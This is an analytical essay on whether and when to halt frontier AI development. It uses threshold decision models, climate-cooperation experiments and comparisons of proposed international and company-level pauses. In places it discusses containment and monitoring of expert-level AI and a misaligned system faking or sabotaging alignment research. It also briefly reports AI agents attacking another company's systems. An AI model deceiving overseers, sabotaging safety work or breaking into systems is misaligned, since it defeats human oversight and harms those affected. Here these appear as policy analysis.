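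Ryan Greenblatt raised a related objection in an online discussion of a MIRI essay. MIRI says its case does not depend on takeoff speed, but Greenblatt thought the essay relied on a very fast takeoff because it left out a period when AI is roughly as capable as people and could help with safety work. Greenblatt found it plausible that this period would last at least six months to a year. Another critic in the discussion thought a three-year period would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A MIRI supporter answered that people counting on such a period were too sure of what it would look like.

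Greenblatt's objection is a sound criticism of MIRI's confidence but a weaker argument against the policy. Cutting MIRI's 90% chance of extinction to a third would leave 30%, three times the level at which Scher and colleagues think a halt is justified. The objection would count for more against an early halt if the long, slow period were reasonably certain, but recent evidence has made it less certain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

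Christiano has changed his position too. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

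## How wide a safety margin does an unknown threshold call for?

People who want to stop AI now can't say how far off the danger threshold is. They are asking everyone to give up fairly certain benefits to avoid a loss that could be one step away or fifty. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for fisheries, groundwater and the climate. Their work helps show which beliefs about the AI threshold would justify stopping early, though it can't locate the threshold.

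### A rule for the next step

Divide AI progress into equal steps, for instance a year's progress at today's pace. Each step brings a benefit b, and crossing the threshold costs L. The hazard rate h is the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step did. The next step is worth taking only if

b > h × L.

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps, and each step is worth 1. The first step has a hazard, or chance of crossing the threshold, of 1/10. If it doesn't cross, nine possible places remain, so the second step has a hazard of 1/9. The hazard keeps rising with each step that doesn't cross.

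| Step | Hazard | Expected loss if L = 5 | Expected loss if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 20% | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 25% | 1.25 | 12.5 |

With L = 50, the first step gains 1 but carries an expected loss of 5, so it is best not to take it. With L = 5, the first five steps are worth taking, the sixth breaks even on average, and the seventh has an expected loss greater than its gain.

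Anyone who sets out to take those five steps has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. On average they gain the benefit of four steps, because crossing the threshold ends the series early, and lose the equivalent of 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. The plan would be mad if the catastrophe were extinction, and it makes sense here only because the catastrophe is no worse than losing five steps of progress.

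When the threshold is spread evenly over a range, the rule means stopping L/b steps below the top of the range, or at the bottom if the range is shorter than that. This is a problem for anyone who argues for a halt from ignorance alone. If the range is 200 steps long instead of ten and L is still 50, the rule allows 150 steps, because the chance that the first step crosses the threshold has fallen to 0.5%. Being less sure where the threshold lies can be a reason to continue if the extra uncertainty is about distant steps. The case for an early halt requires a substantial probability that the threshold lies within the next few steps.

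### How many steps is everything worth?

L is hard to estimate on its own but a little easier to estimate relative to the benefit of a step. If each step permanently makes life 2% better, losing everything would wipe out as much value as 50 steps add. If each step makes life 20% better, that number falls to five. A temporary halt only postpones these gains, so skipping a step loses less and L/b is higher.

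The example also assumed that a threshold is certain to lie within the next ten steps, which many people doubt. The next table varies the chance that a threshold lies within those steps, but keeps it equally likely to be at each one. Each step is again worth 1.

| Chance of a threshold within ten steps | Hazard of first step | Hazard of tenth step | Stop at once if L is above | Take all ten if L is below |
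|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 11 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5% | 9.1% | 20 | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 100 | 91 |

If L is 1,000, everyone in the table should stop at once, whether they think a threshold is certain or only 10% likely. If L is 50, the person at 10% should take all ten steps and everyone else should take none. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. If the ten steps cover the whole way to superintelligence, that holds when L is above 100, meaning each step permanently improves life by less than 1%. If each step improved life by 2%, the chance of extinction would have to be above 20% to justify a halt. The claim is easier to defend for a temporary halt, but it still depends on how much good each step would do.

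Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a threshold exists also has almost no room to stop partway, because doing so is best only if L is between 91 and 100. Someone who is sure that a threshold exists has much more room, but only if L is fairly small.

### Is survival reassuring?

In the first example, every safe step makes the next one more dangerous because the threshold is certain to lie within a fixed range. Other beliefs about the threshold give different results.

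If the hazard rate is constant, the rule is to stop now or never. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. Every step is then a bad bet when L is above 20. When L is below 20, every step is a good bet, so anyone following the rule will continue until the catastrophe happens, which is more likely than not by the fourteenth step. Someone who believes the hazard rate is constant has no reason to go a bit further and then stop, unless something else changes, such as the benefits shrinking or alignment improving.

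If the hazard rate falls with each safe step, surviving is a reason to continue. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scaling is harmless however far it goes, and a 50% chance that each step carries a 20% risk. The first step then has a hazard of 10%. After ten safe steps, the probability that scaling is dangerous has fallen to about 10%, and the hazard to about 2%. With L = 50, the expected loss is 5 for the first step and just under 1 for the eleventh, so the eleventh is worth taking even though the first was not.

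The one-step rule can also give the wrong answer here. If there are 100 steps to take, someone who commits to all of them gains about 52 on average and loses 25 on average, although under the rule they would have stopped before the first. They have to take some steps that aren't worth taking on their own to reach later ones that are. This is the simple model's best argument for continuing, but it fails once L is above about 105, because a 50% chance of losing that much outweighs the average gain.

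Models far above MIRI's proposed cap have caused no catastrophe. That should encourage someone who suspects there may be no threshold, but someone who is sure there is one below superintelligence should conclude that it is now closer.

### Standing still

Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, studied a pollutant that triggers a disaster at some unknown level. They found an interval of levels at which the best policy is to hold steady, emitting only as much as nature removes. If people ignore the risk, there is a single best level to move towards from any starting point.

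The interval exists because levels already reached have turned out to be safe, so retreating from them gives up benefits without making anyone safer, while going higher is still a gamble. In the example with L = 5, nobody should go beyond step six. But a government that takes office at step seven should stay there, since retreating to step five would lose two steps of benefit and remove no risk.

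This supports a halt at today's frontier better than one far below it. MIRI's draft would cap new training well below the scale developers have already reached, and the model doesn't justify so low a cap if a given amount of compute always produces the same capability. The obvious justification is algorithmic progress, which is outside the model.

The model also assumes that holding still is safe. Tsur and Zemel (2007), in *Bio-economic resource management under threats of environmental catastrophes*, distinguish an unknown fixed threshold from disasters that strike at random. People can avoid crossing a fixed threshold entirely by going no further, but the chance of a random disaster depends on the current level and persists for as long as they stay there. AI probably carries both kinds of risk. If terrorists could use existing models to cause a catastrophe in any given year, a halt at the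 frontier would leave that danger in place, and there would be a case for going back to a lower level.

Tsur and Zemel also point out that the size of the penalty determines how cautious to be only when people don't know exactly where the threshold is. When they do know, the size of the penalty hardly matters, because they stop short of the threshold.

In climate economics, an unknown threshold can call for fairly modest caution. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates a policymaker who learns about a climate tipping point by watching how the system responds in each period. The possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C, which is a real margin but far from a halt. The tipping points in the model change how the climate behaves but leave a policymaker able to respond, so the loss is much smaller than extinction.

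Scientists who study planetary boundaries are more cautious. Steffen, Richardson and colleagues (2015), in *Planetary boundaries*, appeal to the precautionary principle in setting limits on human pressure on the Earth, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Each limit has a zone of uncertainty, and scientists put the boundary at the safe end of it, as P2P Foundation's *Planetary Boundaries* explains. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) gives the example of the polar ice sheets, which seem to have tipped in the past between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the boundary is set at 350, the low end of that range.

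In the simple model, it is right to stop at the safe end of the uncertain zone whenever L/b is larger than the zone's width. The practice is therefore a special case of the rule, suited to very large losses. Applying it to AI would still require someone to decide where the uncertain zone begins, and people who disagree about the danger also dispute that starting point.

### Harm that takes time to appear

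Ice takes a long time to melt, so the survival of the ice sheets so far is little evidence that passing 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide was safe. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) model this kind of delay. Crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives only after a random wait, and until then nobody can tell that anything has gone wrong. They call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past".

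The ten-step example can show how much this matters. Say that people have taken five steps, and that a triggered catastrophe has a 50% chance of arriving in each year that follows. With no delay, five quiet steps would prove that the threshold is further on. With the delay, the legacy depends on how fast people went:

| Pace of the five steps | Chance that a catastrophe is already on its way |
|---|---|
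| One a year | 28% |
| One every six months | 36% |
| All at once, just now | 50% |
| One a year, followed by a three-year wait | 5% |

The faster people advance, the less they learn from having survived so far, because harms from recent steps may not have surfaced yet. A pause is therefore informative even if nobody does any research during it, since it gives those harms time to appear. This applies to AI to the extent that its harms are delayed, as some are. OpenAI, for example, recognised its agents' attack on Hugging Face about eight weeks after the first signs of trouble. If progress has doubled in speed, each month without visible harm is also weaker evidence about the newest models than it used to be.

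Delay doesn't always favour caution, though. A loss that comes later counts for less if people discount the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year and an average wait of 50 years, Liski and Salanié's formula reduces the expected loss to 40% of what it would be if it came immediately. (Many people would object to discounting extinction in this way.)

A large legacy can make the best policy more or less cautious. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. After the first crack the skater can still turn back, and the damage depends on how far from the shore the ice breaks. If retreating reduces the damage, the best policy is to pull back, wait until the danger has probably passed, and then return to the earlier level. In one of their simulations, a government facing an epidemic begins with a complete lockdown and later lets infections rise back to their initial level.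 If retreating helps very little, a large legacy makes the best policy less cautious, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

The fatalist result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be total whatever people did beforehand, but it should persuade only those who think the threshold has probably been crossed already. If today's models are very unlikely to be past it, the legacy is small and the ordinary rule applies.

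### What a halt could teach

A halt is much more valuable if researchers can use the time to find out where the threshold is. If they learn nothing during the halt, it only postpones the risk.

In the ten-step example, someone who knew exactly where the threshold was could take every step before it and then stop, gaining 4.5 on average. Without that knowledge, the best plan is worth 1.5 when L = 5 and nothing when L = 50. Learning the location would therefore be worth up to three steps' benefit when L = 5 and up to four and a half when L = 50. Even if researchers could tell only whether the threshold was in the first five steps or the last five, the best plan with L = 50 would be worth 2.5, because half the time people could safely take five steps.

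Research that makes the next step safer has a similar effect, since it lowers h. Both possibilities assume that people can learn something useful during a halt. In Tsur and Zemel's model they can't, because the only way to discover the threshold is to cross it, and a planner who has stopped has no reason to start again. An advocate of a temporary halt therefore has to believe that researchers can learn a lot about dangerous AI from AI that isn't yet dangerous.

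### One threshold and ten governments

All of this assumes a single decision-maker. If rivals go ahead anyway, one developer's restraint removes less risk, and how much less depends on how the danger arises. If the danger begins at a certain level of capability and a rival is about to reach that level, holding back removes none of it. But if each training run independently carries a 10% risk, two runs together carry a 19% risk, and a developer that forgoes its run still lowers the total to 10%.

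Each actor also bears only part of the loss. Suppose crossing the threshold causes a loss of 50, shared equally among ten countries, and a country that takes a step keeps the whole benefit of 1. The world as a whole should stop at once. But each country stands to lose only 5, so a government that judges the danger correctly but considers only its own people will take five steps, with a 50% chance of catastrophe for everyone.

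Barrett and Dannenberg tested something close to this on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and contribute them to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The players first announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge, then contributed in a single round.

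The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. Some groups knew it was exactly 150, while others knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed.

The theory applies the rule for the next step in reverse. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 directly, for a net cost of €0.95. Once the pool has reached the range, each such chip also lowers the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the range's width in chips. Buying it is therefore worthwhile as long as the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

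| Where the threshold could be | One player's return on a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the theory predicted it would. In the 145 to 155 version, even the six groups that did not make certain of escaping the loss had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. When the range widened to 140 to 160, no group escaped. In the widest version, each extra €1 chip would have been worth €2 to the ten players together, but only 20 cents to the player who bought it.

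An earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect. If that carries over to AI, governments could cooperate while disagreeing about whether superintelligence would kill everyone or only most people, but disagreement about when it becomes dangerous would harm cooperation more. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffers most when players don't know the odds for where the threshold lies, as is the case for governments with AI.

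The dividing line depends on the size of the loss, which makes the result less gloomy than it looks. If the players had stood to lose €150 each, the line would have been at a width of about 158 chips, and even the 100 to 200 version would have been on the good side of it. A government that believed its whole population was at stake might hold back despite great uncertainty. But it would also have to trust other governments to hold back, and in every version of the game contributing nothing was a stable outcome too.

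*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six, with $40 each to spend. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, 30% of groups contributed that much. Other groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. When the warning narrowed it to between $84 and $156, 40% of groups reached $120, and when it narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70% did. There were only ten groups of each kind, and the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. Even with the narrowest range, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though it would have cost each player only $22.

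Uncertainty doesn't always do damage. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested 750 people and found no significant effect of uncertainty when the average threshold required half of the players' money, but a significant one when it required three-quarters. Groups contributed more after a warning that the threshold was closer than expected, but possibly too late to avoid it. For AI, this suggests that uncertainty does the most damage when restraint requires large sacrifices.

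### Would an arbitrary line help?

If nobody can find the real threshold, governments could agree on an artificial one. A limit such as 10^24 FLOP is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can know exactly where it is, so it might restore the conditions under which the students cooperated.

The climate negotiations are a partial test. In 2009, governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C. Hurlstone and colleagues note that scientists do not hold that 2°C is the threshold for dangerous change. The limit still gave negotiators a common target, and they report evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. But within a year the negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead, and greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising. A limit chosen for convenience is easy to renegotiate, and crossing it does not in itself hurt anyone.

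The students responded to the penalty. In the widest version of the game, a player who bought a €1 chip was 80 cents worse off. A fine of more than 80 cents for each missing chip would have made contributing worthwhile, without anyone needing to know where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly argue that when fear of crossing a natural threshold fails to deter countries, they need to enforce limits on one another, as they did with trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

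So a conspicuous line could help with AI, provided that states can detect violations and will punish them promptly. For this purpose, the line's exact position matters less than whether it is hard to dispute. "No training runs larger than the ones we have already done" is a more natural limit than a figure 30% higher, which would encourage someone to propose 40%. Even so, algorithmic progress could take states past the real threshold while they all stayed within a compute limit.

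### Does the argument prove too much?

Every step of any technology carries some risk. Critics say that if an unknown chance of disaster were enough to justify a halt, people should have given up electricity and vaccines.

The rule doesn't have this consequence, because it weighs the risk against the benefit. Suppose a new kind of chemical plant has a 1% chance of an accident costing five times as much as the plant is worth. The expected loss is 5% of the benefit, so building it makes sense. If the accident happens, the survivors can build the next one better. Most technologies pass, either because a catastrophe is extremely unlikely or because people would recover from it.

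The objection does succeed against one version of the argument. Some people treat extinction as an infinite loss, since it would also prevent all future generations. If L is infinite, no step with any risk of extinction is worth taking, whether that risk is 10% or one in a trillion. The rule then forbids practically everything. It even forbids a halt, because a world without better AI might be slightly more likely to die out in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Anyone who gives extinction this much weight has to compare the risk of extinction from taking a step with the risk from waiting. If waiting a year adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction from other causes, a step that avoids the wait has to add less than that. The size of the loss doesn't affect this comparison, since it is the same on both sides.

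A harder version of the objection is that the same reasoning would apparently have stopped AI in 2019, when GPT-2 was OpenAI's newest model, because nobody knew where the threshold was then either. It might also have stopped AI at GPT-4 in 2023, and the world would have gone without everything developers have built since. The absence of a disaster so far doesn't prove that stopping would have been wrong, because developers may have taken an unwise risk and been lucky. But if the reasoning supports stopping at every level of capability, we need some other reason to stop at this one in particular.

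An advocate of an early halt has to show that the next step is more dangerous than the step after GPT-2 was. There is evidence that it is, since GPT-2 couldn't speed up AI research or break into another company's computers, and current models have done both. This evidence raises h for the next step, though nobody can say by how much. The case for stopping here rests far more on this evidence than on the threshold being unknown.

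## Why do some who fear superintelligence want to stop later?

A temporary halt is most useful if researchers can learn to make dangerous AI safe by studying AI that isn't dangerous yet. Supporters of a late halt doubt that researchers could learn enough this way, or that governments could maintain a halt for the decades the research might take. They would rather use any period of international cooperation to build stronger AI under supervision and have it work on alignment.

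### Ten years from a deal to superintelligence

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, the year-by-year story in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and says that without the deal it describes, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 instead of 2040.

The plan begins with chips because neither government trusts the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips using customer records and the size of modern data centres. The two governments would move those chips to sites that both can inspect, and send inspectors to the few factories that make new ones. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

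The shared ceiling on capability then rises until companies reach AI at the level of top human experts, about five years into the deal. Companies pause at that level for about five more years while these systems work on alignment. The pause ends only once researchers have very high confidence that superintelligence will be aligned.

MIRI's agreement would restrict work on better algorithms, while Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A company that can't keep a discovery secret has less reason to race for it. But anyone with hidden chips could also use the published methods, so the plan is designed to get most of its progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

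Plan S is a shutdown of AI progress. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, gives MIRI's draft as an example of Plan S. The version he likes best would halt capability gains for at least three to five years. Developers would then scale to top-expert AI and eventually to superintelligence, as they would under Plan A, but much more slowly. Lifland thinks either plan would be a big improvement on having no deal.

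### How long would a deal last?

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because international deals might fail. He estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that a deal would dissolve or be badly weakened within five years, with each outcome accounting for about half of that, but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

If the yearly rate of decline, d, is constant, then

(1 − d)^5 = 0.60 to 0.65,

which makes d about 8–10% a year. The same rate gives these figures for longer periods:

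| Years since the deal began | Deals still sound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74–77% |
| 5 | 60–65% |
| 10 | 36–42% |
| 20 | 13–18% |
| 30 | 5–8% |

Someone who thinks alignment needs a 30-year halt in progress is therefore relying on a deal that has at most a one-in-twelve chance of lasting that long without failing. If only dissolution counts as failure, roughly a quarter of deals would last 30 years.

The table also counts against Plan A, whose ten years would outlast most deals. If the deal collapsed in year seven, the rivals would have AI as good as the best human experts, and restarting a race from there would be much worse than restarting it from today's frontier. Lifland answers that those systems would have done a lot of useful work by then. If the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would already have produced more alignment research than Plan S would have, though Plan S would still have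 bought time.

The rate might not be constant, however. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011 for ten years, according to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026). Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in January 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. A deal with a 9% chance of failing each year has about a 32% chance of lasting the twelve years from 2011 to 2023, so New START's record is reasonably consistent with Lifland's estimate. But the risk was concentrated around the treaty's original expiry date and after the invasion. An AI deal with no expiry date would avoid at least the first of these risks.

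The failure rate could also fall with age, because the deals that survive tend to be the ones less likely to fail. Suppose half of all possible deals would fail at 2% a year and the other half at 19%. About 37% would fail within five years, in line with Lifland's estimate, but 27% would still hold after 30 years, over four times as many as under a constant rate with the same five-year result.

But better technology makes a deal to halt harder to enforce. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a government that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. After that, the deal would offer much less protection. And if chips and algorithms improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors will no longer be able to verify compliance.

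Finally, the rate at which deals fail may depend on the plan. Lifland guesses that they would fail more often under Plan S, because the stronger AI available under Plan A could help develop technologies that stabilise the agreement. He isn't confident, since AI progress could be destabilising in other ways. Another supporter of Plan A pointed out that a secret project matters less if the public frontier keeps moving ahead of it. Under Plan S, the frontier stands still, so a cheat can overtake it.

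### What stronger AI would have to contribute

Under both plans, alignment research has to finish before the deal collapses, so it matters a lot how much AI speeds up that research. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of work at today's pace. Under a strict Plan S, people do all of it. Under Plan A, they work at today's pace for five years, and then AI at the level of top experts multiplies their speed.

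| Speed-up after year five | Time needed | Deal lasts, at 9% decline a year | Deal lasts, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 7.5 years | 49% | 93% |
| Twofold | 17.5 years | 19% | 84% |
| None, or a strict Plan S | 30 years | 6% | 74% |

Plan A adds the danger that the stronger AI causes the catastrophe while people are using it. With a tenfold speed-up and a 9% rate of decline, the probability of this would have to reach 88% before Plan S became the better choice. At a 1% rate of decline, the threshold falls to 20% with a tenfold speed-up and 12% with a twofold speed-up.

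This simple model undervalues Plan S because it counts every collapsed deal as a total failure. It also assumes people won't change, though some supporters of a long pause hope to use the time to raise human intelligence. Still, the model helps explain why Lifland thinks the two plans would be close in value, with Plan S possibly ahead, if the risk of decline were very low. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within perhaps 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

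In the model, the benefit of Plan A depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research. One critic, in an online discussion of the plan, said that alignment research is not limited by the things current AI is good at or is on course to become good at. If so, AI would barely speed up that research, and Plan A would take its extra risk for almost no benefit. Today's AI does speed up AI research, but much of that is coding and experiments with measurable results. There is no agreed measure of progress on aligning a superintelligence, so the speed-up may not carry over to alignment.

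A second reply, from MIRI, is that AI able to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to rely on. Plan A answers that its systems don't have to be trustworthy at first, because guards and monitors would keep them inside sealed data centres. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this wouldn't contain a superintelligence, but argues that with enough care it would contain AI at the level of top human experts.

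Containment might stop such a system from escaping, but a system with the wrong goals could still hand over alignment work with a flaw that nobody notices. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges the problem, and says that an early task would be to use whatever work people can get from these systems to reach the point where they don't fake alignment research. That might succeed, since people can often check an argument they couldn't have found. But MIRI expects the plan to fail at this step, and no experiment on weaker systems can fully settle who is right.

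### "Train nothing new"

Plan A requires officials to keep deciding whether the next increase in capability is safe. If the ceiling rises every three months for five years, they make 20 such decisions. Officials who are right 99% of the time have about an 82% chance of making all 20 without a mistake, and those who are right 95% of the time have about a 36% chance. Many mistakes would be harmless, particularly early on, but towards the end one could be fatal.

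Critics doubt that governments can do this. One wrote that nobody yet knows how to regulate carefully enough to tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and that Plan A makes sense only if governance turns out surprisingly well. Plan S gives officials a much simpler rule, which is to train no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Societies have managed something similar with human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power. Another critic thought Plan A might even weaken a deal, because it moves past a natural line that everyone can see.

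Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that a catastrophe from scaling too fast is more likely under Plan A. But anyone who eventually wants superintelligence must make those judgements at some point. Under Plan S, officials would make them later and more slowly, provided the deal survives that long. In an online discussion, one participant suggested that the body running MIRI's treaty could start approving models once developers produced good safety arguments. A Plan A supporter replied that this would then be Plan A.

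The two plans differ mostly in their first decade. Plan S is better at preventing a fatal misjudgement in those years, and Plan A is more likely to have produced useful results if the deal breaks down. Someone who expects treaties to last and AI researchers to be treacherous should choose Plan S. I find it harder to say what someone who fears both treaty collapse and treacherous AI researchers should choose.

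### Should one company stop alone?

Both plans need a deal between governments, and there may never be one. Without one, careful companies have to decide what to do while their rivals race. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development, but warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

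On 31 October, Alexander (2026) set out a fallback in *Against SURA*, "Plan C", for a world that fails to get a global pause. (He loosely calls any global pause "Plan A", including Plan S.) The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next rival lasts, and spend that time on alignment research. Just before the rival catches up, they would release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander wants them to wait until the last possible moment to pause, so that they can do the research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous and prefers a global pause.

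Alexander argues against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that careful companies, their employees and even whole countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He thinks it gives up the chance to carry out Plan C well for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

Plan C needs a lead, though, and leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use. Kokotajlo thinks even three months would be absurdly short. The companies would also have to recognise the last safe moment when it came, which is a long-standing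 weakness of the surgical pause.

Three days after Alexander's post, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended a milder kind of stopping in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that a frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company could define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

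Suppose such a pause costs a company one month of its lead if nobody follows, and that a month of research on the brink of superintelligence is worth five months now. If others do follow, everyone gains two years of research at today's pace. With a chance p that they follow, the attempt is worthwhile when

24p > 5(1 − p),

or when p is above about 17%. A company with only a month's lead would be risking all of it, but would also have had little to spend under Plan C.

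Alexander could reply that a company should promise to pause only if its rivals do, and so risk nothing. Irving doubts that this is easier to arrange. The company would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Stopping first gives rivals something definite to respond to. Irving seems right that a conditional pause avoids most of Alexander's objections, since Alexander defines SURA as stopping with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

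Others object to Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says it amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing, because both would have "the good guys" build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would come without one. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls to stop would help on balance even if no pause happens.

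In a later reply to Buterin, Alexander compared unilateral stopping to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this and offers a different comparison, in which a safety company starts building its own doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition.

Which comparison fits depends on how much safer the careful company would be. If it had a 50% chance of building superintelligence safely and its rival had 10%, dropping out would lower the chance of a safe outcome by up to 40 percentage points. If the chances were 5% and 3%, dropping out would lower it by at most two points, and even a modest increase in the chance of a global pause would make up for that. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions therefore have good reason to favour stopping alone, much more than people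 who think it is merely difficult.

### How much delay do the pacing proposals bring?

Most proposals that AI companies support are much weaker than any of these plans. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatories, but it calls only for the tools to slow down and names no capability level at which to use them. Someone who wants to stop today and someone who wants to stop in 2035 could therefore both sign it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that people should build the tools "before we need them".

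A week after the statement came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed four options for American rules, starting with the easiest to carry out:

- The government could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for instance by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- It could require companies to spend, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, including private work on better models.
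- It could bar companies from using their newest models for AI research, perhaps until nine months after training ends. The authors would choose either this or the compute shares, not both.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

They said the government could begin almost immediately, although preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. They saw the pause as a stopgap and thought it might be best to skip it if catastrophic abilities seemed far enough away. By December, Lifland favoured an immediate pause, conditional like Irving's but applied to a whole country. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

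American rules would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The authors want to turn domestic rules into an international deal as early as possible.

They consider the fourth option the best in theory, because it would let companies advance whenever they had a strong case that doing so was safe. As an example, they suggest limiting existential risk to less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year and about 45% over five years. The one-year figure is more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues think justifies a halt. A real limit would have to be far lower, and nobody can measure such small risks.

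In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the same group, Westover (2026) argues against relying on this approach yet, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover adds that a driver who knows exactly where a cliff is should still brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. This is a fair objection to any late halt, including Plan A, though under Plan A the two governments would have practiced holding a ceiling for years before they reached the most dangerous part.

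Amodei's November measures are the mildest of all in their effect. Besides delaying one pretraining run, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. For legislation, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland gives median estimates of the delay from each:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
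|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are a few months apart. It is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but Lifland estimates that it delays the world's arrival at dangerous AI by only two to three days. A short wait before each new model helps more because it slows the loop in which AI builds better AI, and the delays add up.

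Even the 60- to 90-day wait would add less time than the six months a well-prepared government might need to respond to an alarm. Plan A aims for a delay of about ten years, and Plan S for a longer one. Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step and wants it to be longer, but he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects any adequate delay to require an international deal.

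## What does stopping early cost?

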